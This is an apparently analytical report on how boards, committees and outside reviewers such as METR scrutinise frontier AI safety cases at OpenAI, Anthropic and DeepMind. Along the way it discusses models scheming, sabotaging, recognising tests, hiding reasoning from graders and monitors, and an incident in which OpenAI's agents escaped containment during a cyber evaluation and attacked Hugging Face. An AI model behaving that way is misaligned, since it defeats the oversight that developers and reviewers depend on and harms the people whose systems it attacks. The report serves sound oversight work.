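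Several of the guidelines would make an internal reviewer less dependent on colleagues' goodwill. OpenAI recommends storing records of what AI agents do in a form that nobody can alter later. A reviewer could then reconstruct an incident without relying on the memories of the people responsible. The company also recommends monitors that alert someone on call and automatically pause a training run before it causes harm. A worried employee would then not have to persuade colleagues to stop an expensive run, because it would already be paused and someone would have to argue for restarting it.

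Other recommendations would protect the evidence itself. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which training must stop. They should also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward or penalise the model, so that it does not learn to conceal suspicious reasoning.

A model keeps changing during training, so whoever decides whether a run can safely continue the next day must be an employee, or an outsider who already works inside the company and knows its systems.

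## Review by ethics boards and board committees

A board that meets a few times a year can't follow a training run from day to day, but its outside members can object to a release without risking their careers. How well they use that freedom depends on how the company sets up the board, what its members know and how much time they have.

### Designing an ethics board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divide the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process, and resources. They had little earlier research to draw on, so their advice rests mainly on argument and examples from a few real boards.

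Some of a board's responsibilities require more independence than others. If the head of research threatens to fire anyone who mentions a serious flaw, an engineer who finds one needs to tell someone outside the head of research's control. A board that receives such complaints also hears what management's briefings leave out. Expertise matters more when the board assesses the risks of a particular model or checks how well the company manages risk overall. Schuett and colleagues expect that most ethics board members would lack the specific skills needed to check risk management. If a board takes on all these jobs, members who help the safety team plan its tests will learn a lot about the model but will later have to review their own work. The safety team may also become less careful if it expects the board to catch its mistakes.

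A board's legal structure affects both its independence and its expertise. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract, which makes it more independent of the company and can make its decisions binding, but its members take longer to learn how the company works. An internal board consists of employees, who know whom to ask and can get information easily, but senior management can disband it. One external board could serve several developers and build up more experience than any single company's board, though each developer would have to trust it not to pass secrets to the others. A board member who is allowed to sit in on a research team's meetings will understand the work better, but may grow reluctant to criticise the team.

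A board is more independent if it chooses its own new members and if nobody can remove a member over a decision. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what Facebook and Instagram may remove, works partly this way, and its members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. But members who choose their successors may not recognise the expertise they lack. Schuett and colleagues recommend a mix of technical, ethical and legal knowledge. They also note that senior people can get directors' attention more easily, while junior people often do the actual work. A board of senior people might therefore have less hands-on knowledge than its members' careers suggest.

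Full-time members would learn more about the models, but few qualified people would give up their other work. Those who did would also depend on the board for their income.

A board has more power over the company if its decisions are binding, although the company can still break the contract that makes them binding and pay the penalty. A board that only advises has to persuade people, publish its views or threaten to resign. The board can add expertise by giving an outside specialist a temporary vote on one issue, but it loses some independence if management picks the specialist.

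Voting rules also affect whether a board can stop a release. Suppose a board of nine needs six votes to do so. If three members miss the meeting, the other six must all agree. Schuett and colleagues warn that rules like this bias a board towards inaction, which in this case would let the release go ahead. A company could instead require six votes to approve the release, so that an absent or divided board would delay it. That would fit the principle that a developer has to prove its system safe. A board also needs the right to call its own meetings, or it may have to wait for the people it oversees to call one.

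Finally, the board needs money and information. If the company pays for the board year by year, it can use the budget as leverage. Meta reduces this problem by funding a trust several years in advance, which then funds the Oversight Board's annual budget of $20 million. It is harder to make the board's information independent of the company. Managers can quickly give the board what it needs, but may leave out bad news or bury it in a long document. Board members who gather information themselves, for example by talking to employees they trust, get a less filtered view, but this takes more of their time. Employees' complaints can also be too negative, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to cross-check several sources.

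### Google's council and Axon's board

In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, including computer scientists, a philosopher and a former diplomat. The council could only give advice. It planned to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions.

Two of the appointees were controversial, and employees petitioned to remove them. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced his resignation on Twitter. Google closed the council a week after announcing it, before the members could review any products. Schuett and colleagues blame the failure partly on the choice of members, and suggest that a company give this task to a special committee with enough time and expertise. A company that can close a board this quickly could also close one that reviews safety cases just before an unwelcome verdict.

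Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted about three years. Its eleven members met officially twice a year and had informal contact in between. The Policing Project, a non-profit, did research for the members and drafted their reports. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, so someone who attended both meetings earned $15,000 a year. Few members would have depended on that income, but it paid for little of their time.

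The board included law professors, such as Barry Friedman and Danielle Citron, and AI experts, such as the computer scientist Wael Abd-Almageed. In 2019 the board recommended against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

In June 2022, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced plans to develop drones with Tasers for use in schools. According to Schuett and colleagues, it had not consulted its ethics board first. Nine of the eleven members publicly resigned, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project. The resignations probably helped to delay the product, but they also ended the board's work. Members can resign only once, and resigning works best when the public can easily understand the product. Few customers would understand a mass resignation over hacking exercises that did not predict real attacks.

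Neither board reviewed a safety case for a frontier model. Their histories show more about a board's power to object than about its ability to find technical errors.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee that OpenAI's directors formed in May 2024 was not independent of management. According to OpenAI (2024), its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

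Later that year, after a 90-day review, the committee recommended changes to its own structure. Altman was no longer a member, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The Decoder reported that the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the technology company Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer who had worked at Sony. Kolter has the closest technical knowledge of models. Nakasone once led US Cyber Command, so he knows a good deal about one of the main risks. The four have more expertise than one might expect on a part-time board, though none had made a career in safety cases.

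The committee, together with the full board, also gained the power to delay a release. OpenAI reported that the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment for o1, a reasoning model it released in 2024. That assessment served some of the purposes of a safety case, so the committee has at least examined the right kind of evidence.

The committee's formal powers grew again in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. A non-profit foundation now controls a for-profit company, and the committee belongs to the foundation's board. The Delaware attorney general agreed not to object after obtaining several commitments, which are listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Kolter cannot sit on the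 company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. This is a good arrangement because it gives him access without making him responsible for the company's profits. The company's directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety and security.

Kolter later described how the committee uses these powers when he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay "two times" and that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that a board-level body can slow the release of a frontier model. But the public doesn't know which models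 were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about, so his description could fit anything from a two-day delay for a missing appendix to a two-month delay for a dangerous capability.

The coalition's criticisms are mostly about independence and capacity. All the members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Apart from Kolter, the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI promised that by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, a second director would serve only the foundation. It had not named one when the coalition wrote in September. Members who serve on both boards have two sets of duties and may have to check decisions they helped make.

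It is also unclear what the committee knew before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The systems that monitor a model's written reasoning did not cover these evaluations. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. A committee that management briefs mainly before major releases can easily miss a danger that arises during testing.

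### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic took a less direct approach when it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Four of the first five trustees came from public policy, global health and charities. The fifth, Paul Christiano, is a leading researcher on AI alignment, and he left the trust in 2024.

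The trustees own no shares, which removes one common conflict of interest. However, their main power is over who runs the company, and that does little to stop a particular release. A trustee who thinks a safety case is weak can complain to the directors and may later help replace some of them, but the release may be only a week away. Anthropic's October 2024 policy promised the trustees advance notice of releases, which allowed them to object but gave them no vote. It did not ensure that they had the time or technical help to study what they received.

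OpenAI's committee can intervene in a release, while the trustees of Anthropic's trust can influence what kind of directors handle every release. If the directors they choose care about safety and understand the models, the trustees may do more good than a committee that reads each safety case badly. But outsiders would find this hard to judge, because the trustees' influence would show up in other people's decisions.

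### How many hours a review takes

Suppose a board has nine members, and each can spend two eight-hour days on a safety case. Together they have 144 hours. The six outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent around 620 hours, so the board has less than a quarter as much time.

The table compares some other arrangements, counting three months as 13 weeks. Schuett and colleagues describe a light commitment as one or two hours a week and a part-time one as 15 to 20, so the table uses the midpoint of each range.

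| Arrangement | Hours available | Share of 620 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four members, two days each | 64 | 10% |
| Nine members, two days each | 144 | 23% |
| Nine members, 1.5 hours a week for three months | 176 | 28% |
| Nine members, two days each, with two full-time staff for six weeks | 624 | 101% |
| Nine members, 17.5 hours a week for three months | 2,048 | 330% |

Even these figures overstate the time a board has for checking claims, because all its members have to read the same documents. If each spends eight hours reading and four in meetings, the nine members use 108 of their 144 hours, which leaves 36 for checking, or four each. A tenth member would add only four more. The outside reviewers also had to read and meet, but they had many more hours left afterwards.

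A four-person committee like OpenAI's has an even harder job if it also covers everyday products. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), that the committee covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which includes both weapons of mass destruction and chatbots that might harm people's mental health. If the members spend one of their two days on mental health, they have 32 hours between them for everything else.

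A company could solve the problem by paying members to work more. At 17.5 hours a week each, nine members would reach 620 hours in about four weeks. Such an arrangement is possible, since members of Meta's Oversight Board work part-time for a reported six-figure salary. But that board decides cases about posts and accounts. An AI developer would struggle to find nine people who understand frontier models, have no ties to the company and can spare nearly half of every working week.

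Giving the board its own staff is more practical. Two full-time employees could supply 480 hours in six weeks, enough to bring the nine-member board up to the outside reviewers' total. They could repeat tests, interview engineers and tell the members which claims need attention. The board itself should hire them and decide their pay and promotion. If they come on loan from the safety team and expect to return to it, the board gains expertise but loses much of its independence.

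A board of nine people can't assess a whole safety case in 36 hours, but it can check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, or whether anyone changed the passing score after seeing the results. The board could also rely on a review by somebody else, such as internal audit or an outside evaluator. It would then need to know who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer could see and which questions remained open, because if the review is poor, the board will repeat its mistakes.

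### Can a board judge risk without technical skill?

A board that hears only from management may be independent in name only, because its members are free to disagree but have only the facts that the company selected. The evidence on outside directors is consistent with this, since they seemed to help only where they could easily learn about the business.

A defender of boards could reply that specialists estimate what a model can do, while a board decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether the company followed a sound process. A lawyer or a retired general may make these judgments as well as an engineer can. Hospital ethics committees already include people without medical training, because medical knowledge alone does not determine how much risk a patient should bear.

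The reply is right in some cases, including that of OpenAI's model Astra. In early August 2026 the company was unsure whether Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, but by 1 September it had concluded that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

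A board that had to decide in August, with the evidence still in dispute, could have checked the process even if its members didn't know how to hack. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's framework set out no specific safeguards for Critical models, and that the company had intended to update it before any model reached that level. A lawyer reading the framework could have noticed this gap and asked for the missing rules.

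The members could also decide how cautious to be. Let p be the probability that the model meets the threshold. If the company holds back a model that turns out to be below it, the delay costs D. If the company treats a Critical model as an ordinary one, the expected harm is H. Holding the model back is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + H).

If the board thinks the harm would be 19 times as bad as the delay, it should hold the model back when the probability of harm, p, is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. The choice of 19 is largely a judgement about values, which the board is entitled to make, although its members would need some technical advice on how much damage such a model could do.

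Suppose one specialist puts p at 10 per cent and another at 60 per cent. The board can decide without knowing who is right, because both estimates are above 5 per cent. If the estimates are 2 and 30 per cent, the disagreement matters more, but the board should still hold the model back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that the more worried specialist is right. When one mistake is much worse than the other, a board can often make a sensible decision without settling the technical dispute.

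This works only if the board hears from both specialists. If management reports the 2 per cent estimate and leaves out the other, the same calculation would lead the board to approve the release. A briefing can therefore reverse the decision without containing a false statement. To guard against this, the board could ask for every specialist's estimate in writing, with reasons, before the safety team agrees on a common view.

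A board also can't rely on caution alone to decide when to approve a release. In a large company, somebody will usually be worried about a new model, and if the board holds back every model that worries anyone, managers will soon look for ways around it. To approve a release over an objection, the members need to know whether the objection is sound. For Astra, they might have to judge whether the systems in the tests were as well protected as real ones. That requires knowledge of computer security, and a vote among people without it adds nothing.

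The reply works best for questions of process and for deciding how much uncertainty to accept, but it fails when the board has to dismiss a technical warning. Buhl and colleagues suggest that new review bodies could begin by giving advice and take on decision-making powers as they gain experience. This is sensible for the power to approve models. The power to delay them is less risky to grant early, because an inexperienced board that asks for another week of tests usually does less damage than one that approves a dangerous model.

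### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies agreed to set up technical controls on their models and an internal team to check them, and to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.

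They also agreed that each company should name an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the committee would be responsible for making sure the company fixes any problems the team or the evaluator finds.

If the committee received both reports, it would no longer depend on management's account alone, and it could save time by using other reviewers' work. If the reports disagreed, even a committee with little technical knowledge would know where to start asking questions. But the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. If managers choose the evaluator and decide what the evaluator sees, both reports may have the same gap.

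The duties in this clause cover oversight and repairs, not approval of each release. OpenAI's committee already has more power, because it can halt a release. Anthropic's trust is not enough to meet the commitment, because it is not a committee of the board. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They could use those meetings to decide whether a director who also oversees the company's profits counts as independent, and how many hours of staff time a committee should have.

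## Review of finished safety cases by outsiders

The White House accord calls for an outside evaluator but doesn't specify the evaluator's methods. Outsiders had already tried two ways of reviewing a finished safety argument. In 2025 METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, which gave METR confidential records and answered its questions. In 2026 a group of safety engineers and AI specialists reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, using little beyond what DeepMind had published.

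### Two reviews of one report

Anthropic wrote its report as practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company's policy required this kind of argument only for more capable models than it had at the time. Anthropic (2025) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

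Anthropic's argument began with three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while carrying them out, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then assessed how well the evidence ruled out each of nine routes from sabotage to catastrophe, such as a model corrupting safety research. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people.

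Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report internally. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk by the team's leader, connects the team's work to the company policy's requirement for internal review. METR, a nonprofit with no financial relationship to Anthropic, reviewed the report externally.

| | Alignment Stress-Testing team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw** | The same information as the authors | The unredacted report, the internal team's draft review, sample test data and answers from staff |
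| **Agreed with** | The conclusion that the risk was very low | The conclusion that the risk was very low |
| **Disputed** | Some of the framing, reasoning and evidence | The precision of one general claim, and how much the behavioural tests and two of the nine routes had established |
| **Could not check** | No reported gaps in access | Estimates of computing power, and many statements it had to take on trust |

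The internal team checked the report's facts and analyzed many of the results itself. METR could question staff in a shared chat channel, and Anthropic let METR speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

The two favourable verdicts are not fully independent evidence, because METR received the internal team's draft soon after starting its own review. But the draft would also have shown METR where employees already had doubts.

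### What METR disputed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded issues by severity. A significant issue cast real doubt on a claim, while a critical one would probably have changed the main conclusion. The final review had no critical issues, three significant ones and nine minor ones. An earlier draft had six significant and seventeen minor issues, so the review improved the report before its release. Some of the final twelve issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

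METR raised a significant issue with the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought Anthropic had not said how complex the tasks had to be, and had then used the claim to draw conclusions about simpler reasoning that it didn't cover. A reader can find this kind of flaw without access to the model by comparing where the author establishes a claim with where the author uses it.

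METR also thought that Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4's behaviour in tests showed how it would behave elsewhere, since the model might have recognised some of the tests. For two of the nine routes in particular, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the harmful action. If an action is easy, a model's weakness at long tasks provides little reassurance.

Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model was too unreliable to carry out a complicated plan. METR raised a minor issue with this, replying that how easily a model can be tricked has little to do with whether it can carry out such a plan.

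Anthropic had also tested its auditors on models with planted flaws, and the auditors had found them. METR pointed out that the flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. Even auditors who would miss subtle flaws would probably find ones like these, so the test hardly distinguishes good auditors from mediocre ones.

METR wanted Anthropic to identify the most important evidence, so that readers would know which results would change the conclusion if they were wrong. That would help any reviewer who is short of time. If each member of a board has four hours for checking, they would do better to check one essential test than a random page.

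### The question that exposed a mistake

The most useful result of METR's review came from a list of assumptions it expected to rely on. Near the start, METR asked Anthropic to confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. Some were about whether training had rewarded or penalised the model for its written-out reasoning, which can lead the model to hide suspicious steps.

Anthropic first answered that there had been only a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. According to Anthropic, staff had misunderstood one another about this, which became clear only because of METR's questions. The company also said that working with METR had sped up changes to how it trains models.

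Anthropic employees held a mistaken belief about the training process, which went uncorrected until METR, which didn't share that belief, asked for the details behind their answer. Greater technical knowledge can't explain why METR's questions succeeded, because the employees knew the process far better and had access to the relevant information. METR could not have corrected the mistake alone, since only Anthropic could search its own records. A reader of the public report would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

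This is one mistake at a cooperative company, so it doesn't show how often such questions work. The correction may also have been incomplete. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi, discusses the company's August 2026 report and still has a heading about exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

### What METR had to take on trust

Anthropic partly relied on the similarity between Opus 4 and its predecessor, which people had used widely without a catastrophe. As evidence of this similarity, it gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. METR received some of the reasoning behind the estimate but could not verify the numbers. A large error in them would have weakened the comparison.

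METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account broadly matched the company's.

One interview is a very weak check, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one of the company's answers is wrong and 10 per cent of the relevant employees know it. If METR picks n of them at random and they speak freely, the chance that at least one reveals the error is

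1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The chance is 10 per cent with one interview and about 65 per cent with ten. METR would need 22 interviews to reach 90 per cent. The real chance could be higher if METR chose people who worked on the subject in question, or lower if the employees who volunteer are unusually comfortable with the company's answers.

METR also asked whether any employee had reported concerns about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic said it had received no reports of breaches of its policy relating to sabotage. METR had no obvious way to find out whether anyone had been too nervous to report a breach.

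METR considered using its own data to test the monitors that watch Anthropic's models. It decided against it after consulting Anthropic's researchers, judging that the test would show little because the data did not match the behaviour the monitors were meant to catch. That was probably sensible, but a reviewer who often takes the developer's advice about which tests to skip will end up less independent than planned.

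In a separate account of the exercise, METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many claims and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. METR's verdict is therefore a better check on honest mistakes than on dishonesty.

METR's confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to read the review before publication. Anthropic asked for no changes, and METR understood that the company was checking for secrets and would not try to influence the review's conclusions. But this understanding was informal, and another company might use the same right to delay an unfavourable review or argue over its wording.

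METR had confidential access to passages that Anthropic removed from the published report, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the removals. METR judged that the company had good reasons for them and confirmed that it had marked every one. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about what the missing passages contained. Ordinary readers can't judge text they can't see, so this kind of review helps them if they trust the reviewer.

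The review came too late to affect the decision to release Opus 4. Anthropic released the model in May 2025, gave METR a draft on 20 August and published the results on 28 October. That was acceptable for an exercise that the policy did not require, but a safety case meant to justify a release would need a much earlier or much faster review. Bowman expects the process to speed up now that Anthropic has done it once, and says it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for and how to share it.

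### Later reviews and Anthropic's policy

METR did further reviews for Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 went through at least two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) published a review of each, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. Publishing both reviews is good practice because it lets outsiders see whether a developer's changes affected the reviewer's assessment.

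Access seems to have become more routine. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also saw a draft of the internal team's review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that covered the possibility that AI would automate AI research. According to METR (2026), Anthropic supplied an internal review, results from its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and the questions from a survey of employees about their use of models. Survey questions are easy to provide, and they matter because an outsider who sees only that most employees reported a modest benefit can't tell whether the wording of the questions encouraged that answer.

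SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, has also done a pilot review. METR specialises in what AI systems can do on their own, so a company that wants an opinion on pathogens needs another reviewer. However, separate reviews by specialists can miss risks that fall between their subjects.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 requires outside review only in some circumstances, depending on how capable the models are and how much the company removes from the public report. The second condition makes sense, since the public can check less of a report when more of it is missing. However, Anthropic judges how capable its models are and decides what to remove, so it has considerable influence over whether the requirement applies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may also request a review, but according to Zvi it had not done so by the August 2026 report.

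In at least one project, outside reviewers have gained more freedom to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from several developers' internal use of AI, and the developers had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. METR says this is better than earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval, but that the project was not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

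### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro addressed a different question from Anthropic's report. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, DeepMind reasoned, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked one or both.

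If H is severe harm from scheming, S is sufficient stealth and A is sufficient awareness, the argument is

H requires S and A; the model lacks S or A; therefore not H.

The argument is logically valid, and it has the advantage of not requiring DeepMind to prove anything about the model's intentions. But it depends on the first premise. If a model with less stealth could cause severe harm, the conclusion could be false even if the test results were accurate.

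Six reviewers with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing wrote *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests and for setting out the reasoning more clearly than most developers do, then assumed the model was unsafe and tried to show that it was.

#### Scope and terms

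The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind used the safety case in its deployment decision for Gemini 2.5 Pro or intended it only as research. They judged it by the standards appropriate to a deployment decision. If it was only research, some of their complaints are about omissions that would be expected in such work.

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. Elsewhere it had described severe harm as serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and had said that society should decide what qualifies. The reviewers replied that nobody can review a safety claim until the author defines it. They used their own definition: losses of more than $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

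The safety case covered "internal deployment", which was also vague. It could mean use of the model by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search, Gmail and Android. A mistake in Android would have very different consequences from one in a research experiment. DeepMind also did not specify whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards that normally surround it.

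The reviewers also asked how long the conclusion would stay true. Developers want their models to understand their situation, because that makes the models more useful. DeepMind was therefore working to improve some of the abilities that its safety case relied on the models lacking. The reviewers recommended that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

A good lawyer might have found most of these problems, since finding them took patience and close attention to what each word covers, but hardly any knowledge of Gemini. The problems still affect how a decision-maker can use the safety case. An executive who thinks it covers all of Google may rely on it outside its intended scope.

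#### Weakly supported premises

The reviewers then looked for evidence that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm at a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. It listed threat modelling and examples as support for this claim. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short analogy with human employees.

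They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes. People working under normal oversight caused both incidents without any stealth.

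The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, while its argument concerned deliberate harm, but it would still have to supply evidence for that narrower premise. The counter-examples show that the premise needs a proper defence, though they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

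DeepMind cited an expert consensus and two sources for the claim that a model needs basic awareness of its situation. The reviewers read the sources and thought they supported a weaker claim, that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. Outsiders can check citations in this way without anyone's permission.

The team also wrote three counter-cases. One challenged the use of the tests as a basis for such a high-stakes decision, and another challenged the comparison between overseeing an AI system and overseeing an employee. The third came from the reviewers' experience of other industries. They noted that in aviation and nuclear power, testing the finished product is never sufficient, and the operator must also show that the organisation that built it works safely. DeepMind had provided evidence only about the product, and people who have spent their careers testing models might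 not think to ask for evidence about the organisation.

Some of the findings are less persuasive. The reviewers listed many departures from the rules of a particular format for safety arguments, such as its requirement that certain steps be explicitly justified. A missing justification can hide a real gap. But a reader from another tradition might regard some of these departures as matters of style, and a developer could fix them all and still have a bad argument.

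#### What the reviewers could not find out

The reviewers found that DeepMind had published no full list of the ways the model might cause harm, no model of the system and no account of the oversight it intended. They couldn't tell whether these documents existed. DeepMind may have had unpublished answers to several of their objections, so the review doesn't necessarily show that the company had overlooked those issues.

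The steps the DeepMind reviewers describe also don't include rerunning DeepMind's tests. They judged how much the reported results would prove if they were accurate. METR's experience shows why this matters. A false belief about Opus 4's training looked reasonable until staff checked the records. The DeepMind reviewers had no one to ask, so an equivalent error in DeepMind's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro would almost certainly have got past them.

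But they were freer in another respect, because their only obligation to DeepMind was to let it comment on a draft, and they questioned the foundations of its argument. METR's review was more collaborative, and METR accepted Anthropic's list of nine routes to catastrophe as the framework for most of its objections. It agreed that showing a low risk on each route would indicate a low risk overall. METR may have been right, but an outsider who had started without Anthropic's list might have produced a different one.

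A team with safety engineering skills could first examine the published argument and identify its two or three essential premises. Reviewers with access to the company could then focus their limited interviews and tests on those premises. If the first team had reviewed the DeepMind case for a real release decision, its questions about Google's internal deployment would have shown the second team whom to interview.

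#### Advice on team and access

The reviewers think that most successful teams would need a mix of skills similar to theirs. Some of the six had never worked on a safety case before. This suggests that specialists can learn to review safety arguments alongside more experienced colleagues, which is encouraging for a field with few qualified people. Two members each took one branch of DeepMind's argument and then criticised each other's work, which is an easy way to get a second opinion within a small team.

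They accept that developers may have to withhold some evidence for security or competitive reasons. The developer should then disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. How much reviewers see should depend on how much harm a wrong decision could do. They also want each developer to identify the parts of its safety case that it considers weakest.

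It is still unclear how to fit a review into a release schedule. One round of comments, with no reply, took four person-months, and the reviewers left open whether a faster review would work.

### The industry's view

The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. It distinguishes checking the developer's own tests and reasoning from testing the model by different methods. For the Forum, outside assessment also includes work by outsiders who supply skills or staff that the developer lacks, though they should not later count as independent reviewers of that work.

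The Forum acknowledges that documents describe how a safeguard is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works under stress. A review's quality also depends on who does it. The Forum recommends reviewing the design of tests early, while the developer can still change them, and giving reviewers of a whole safety argument enough time to discuss it with its authors over several rounds. METR's review came closer to this than the DeepMind review.

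It also warns reviewers about some common mistakes in safety arguments. A developer may treat a lack of evidence for a danger as proof that the danger is absent, cite the results that support its case and dismiss the others, or underestimate what attackers can do. A generalist could probably use this list to improve most safety cases in a week.

But the Forum would let developers decide when an outside assessment is appropriate, how deep it should go and who should do it. It recommends less outside review for models far from a dangerous threshold, which saves scarce reviewers for the cases that need them most. However, this approach relies on the developer's own tests to measure the distance to the threshold, and faults in those tests are one of the things a reviewer should catch. The Forum acknowledges the shortage of qualified assessors and the lack of technical standards. Its members could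 help with both by paying into a common fund for evaluators and agreeing on what records to share.

### How rules deal with the shortage of reviewers

Lawmakers face the same trade-off as companies. If they demand complete independence and deep expertise, developers may find no one who qualifies, and if they demand too little, the review becomes a formality.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act, tries to define a qualified outsider. Signatories should have independent external evaluators test models that pose the most serious risks. The evaluators need significant knowledge of the relevant risk, experience of testing models, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets.

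The code makes an exception if the developer can't find anyone suitable despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its report to the EU's AI Office why it had no outside evaluator. The code also makes an exception for models similar to ones that have already proved safe.

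It would be unfair to punish a developer for a shortage it didn't cause, but developers have some control over the shortage through the pay, access and contract terms they offer. A company that offers three weeks' work, no access to its records and a right to veto publication may receive no good applications, and could then claim the exception. Regulators could discourage this by asking to see the terms of the offer, and by asking who applied and why the company rejected them.

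The code's main requirement concerns tests of the model, so a developer could meet it without letting any outsider examine the argument that connects the tests to the decision. If DeepMind had hired evaluators to repeat its tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, they might have confirmed every score without questioning whether severe harm requires stealth.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An audit law's effect depends on what the auditor has to decide. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a developer followed its own safety framework, by comparing promises with records. Judging whether the framework was good enough or the safety case's conclusion was right is much harder, and requires auditors who understand frontier models. A company could pass the easier kind of audit with a safety case whose central premise nobody had examined.

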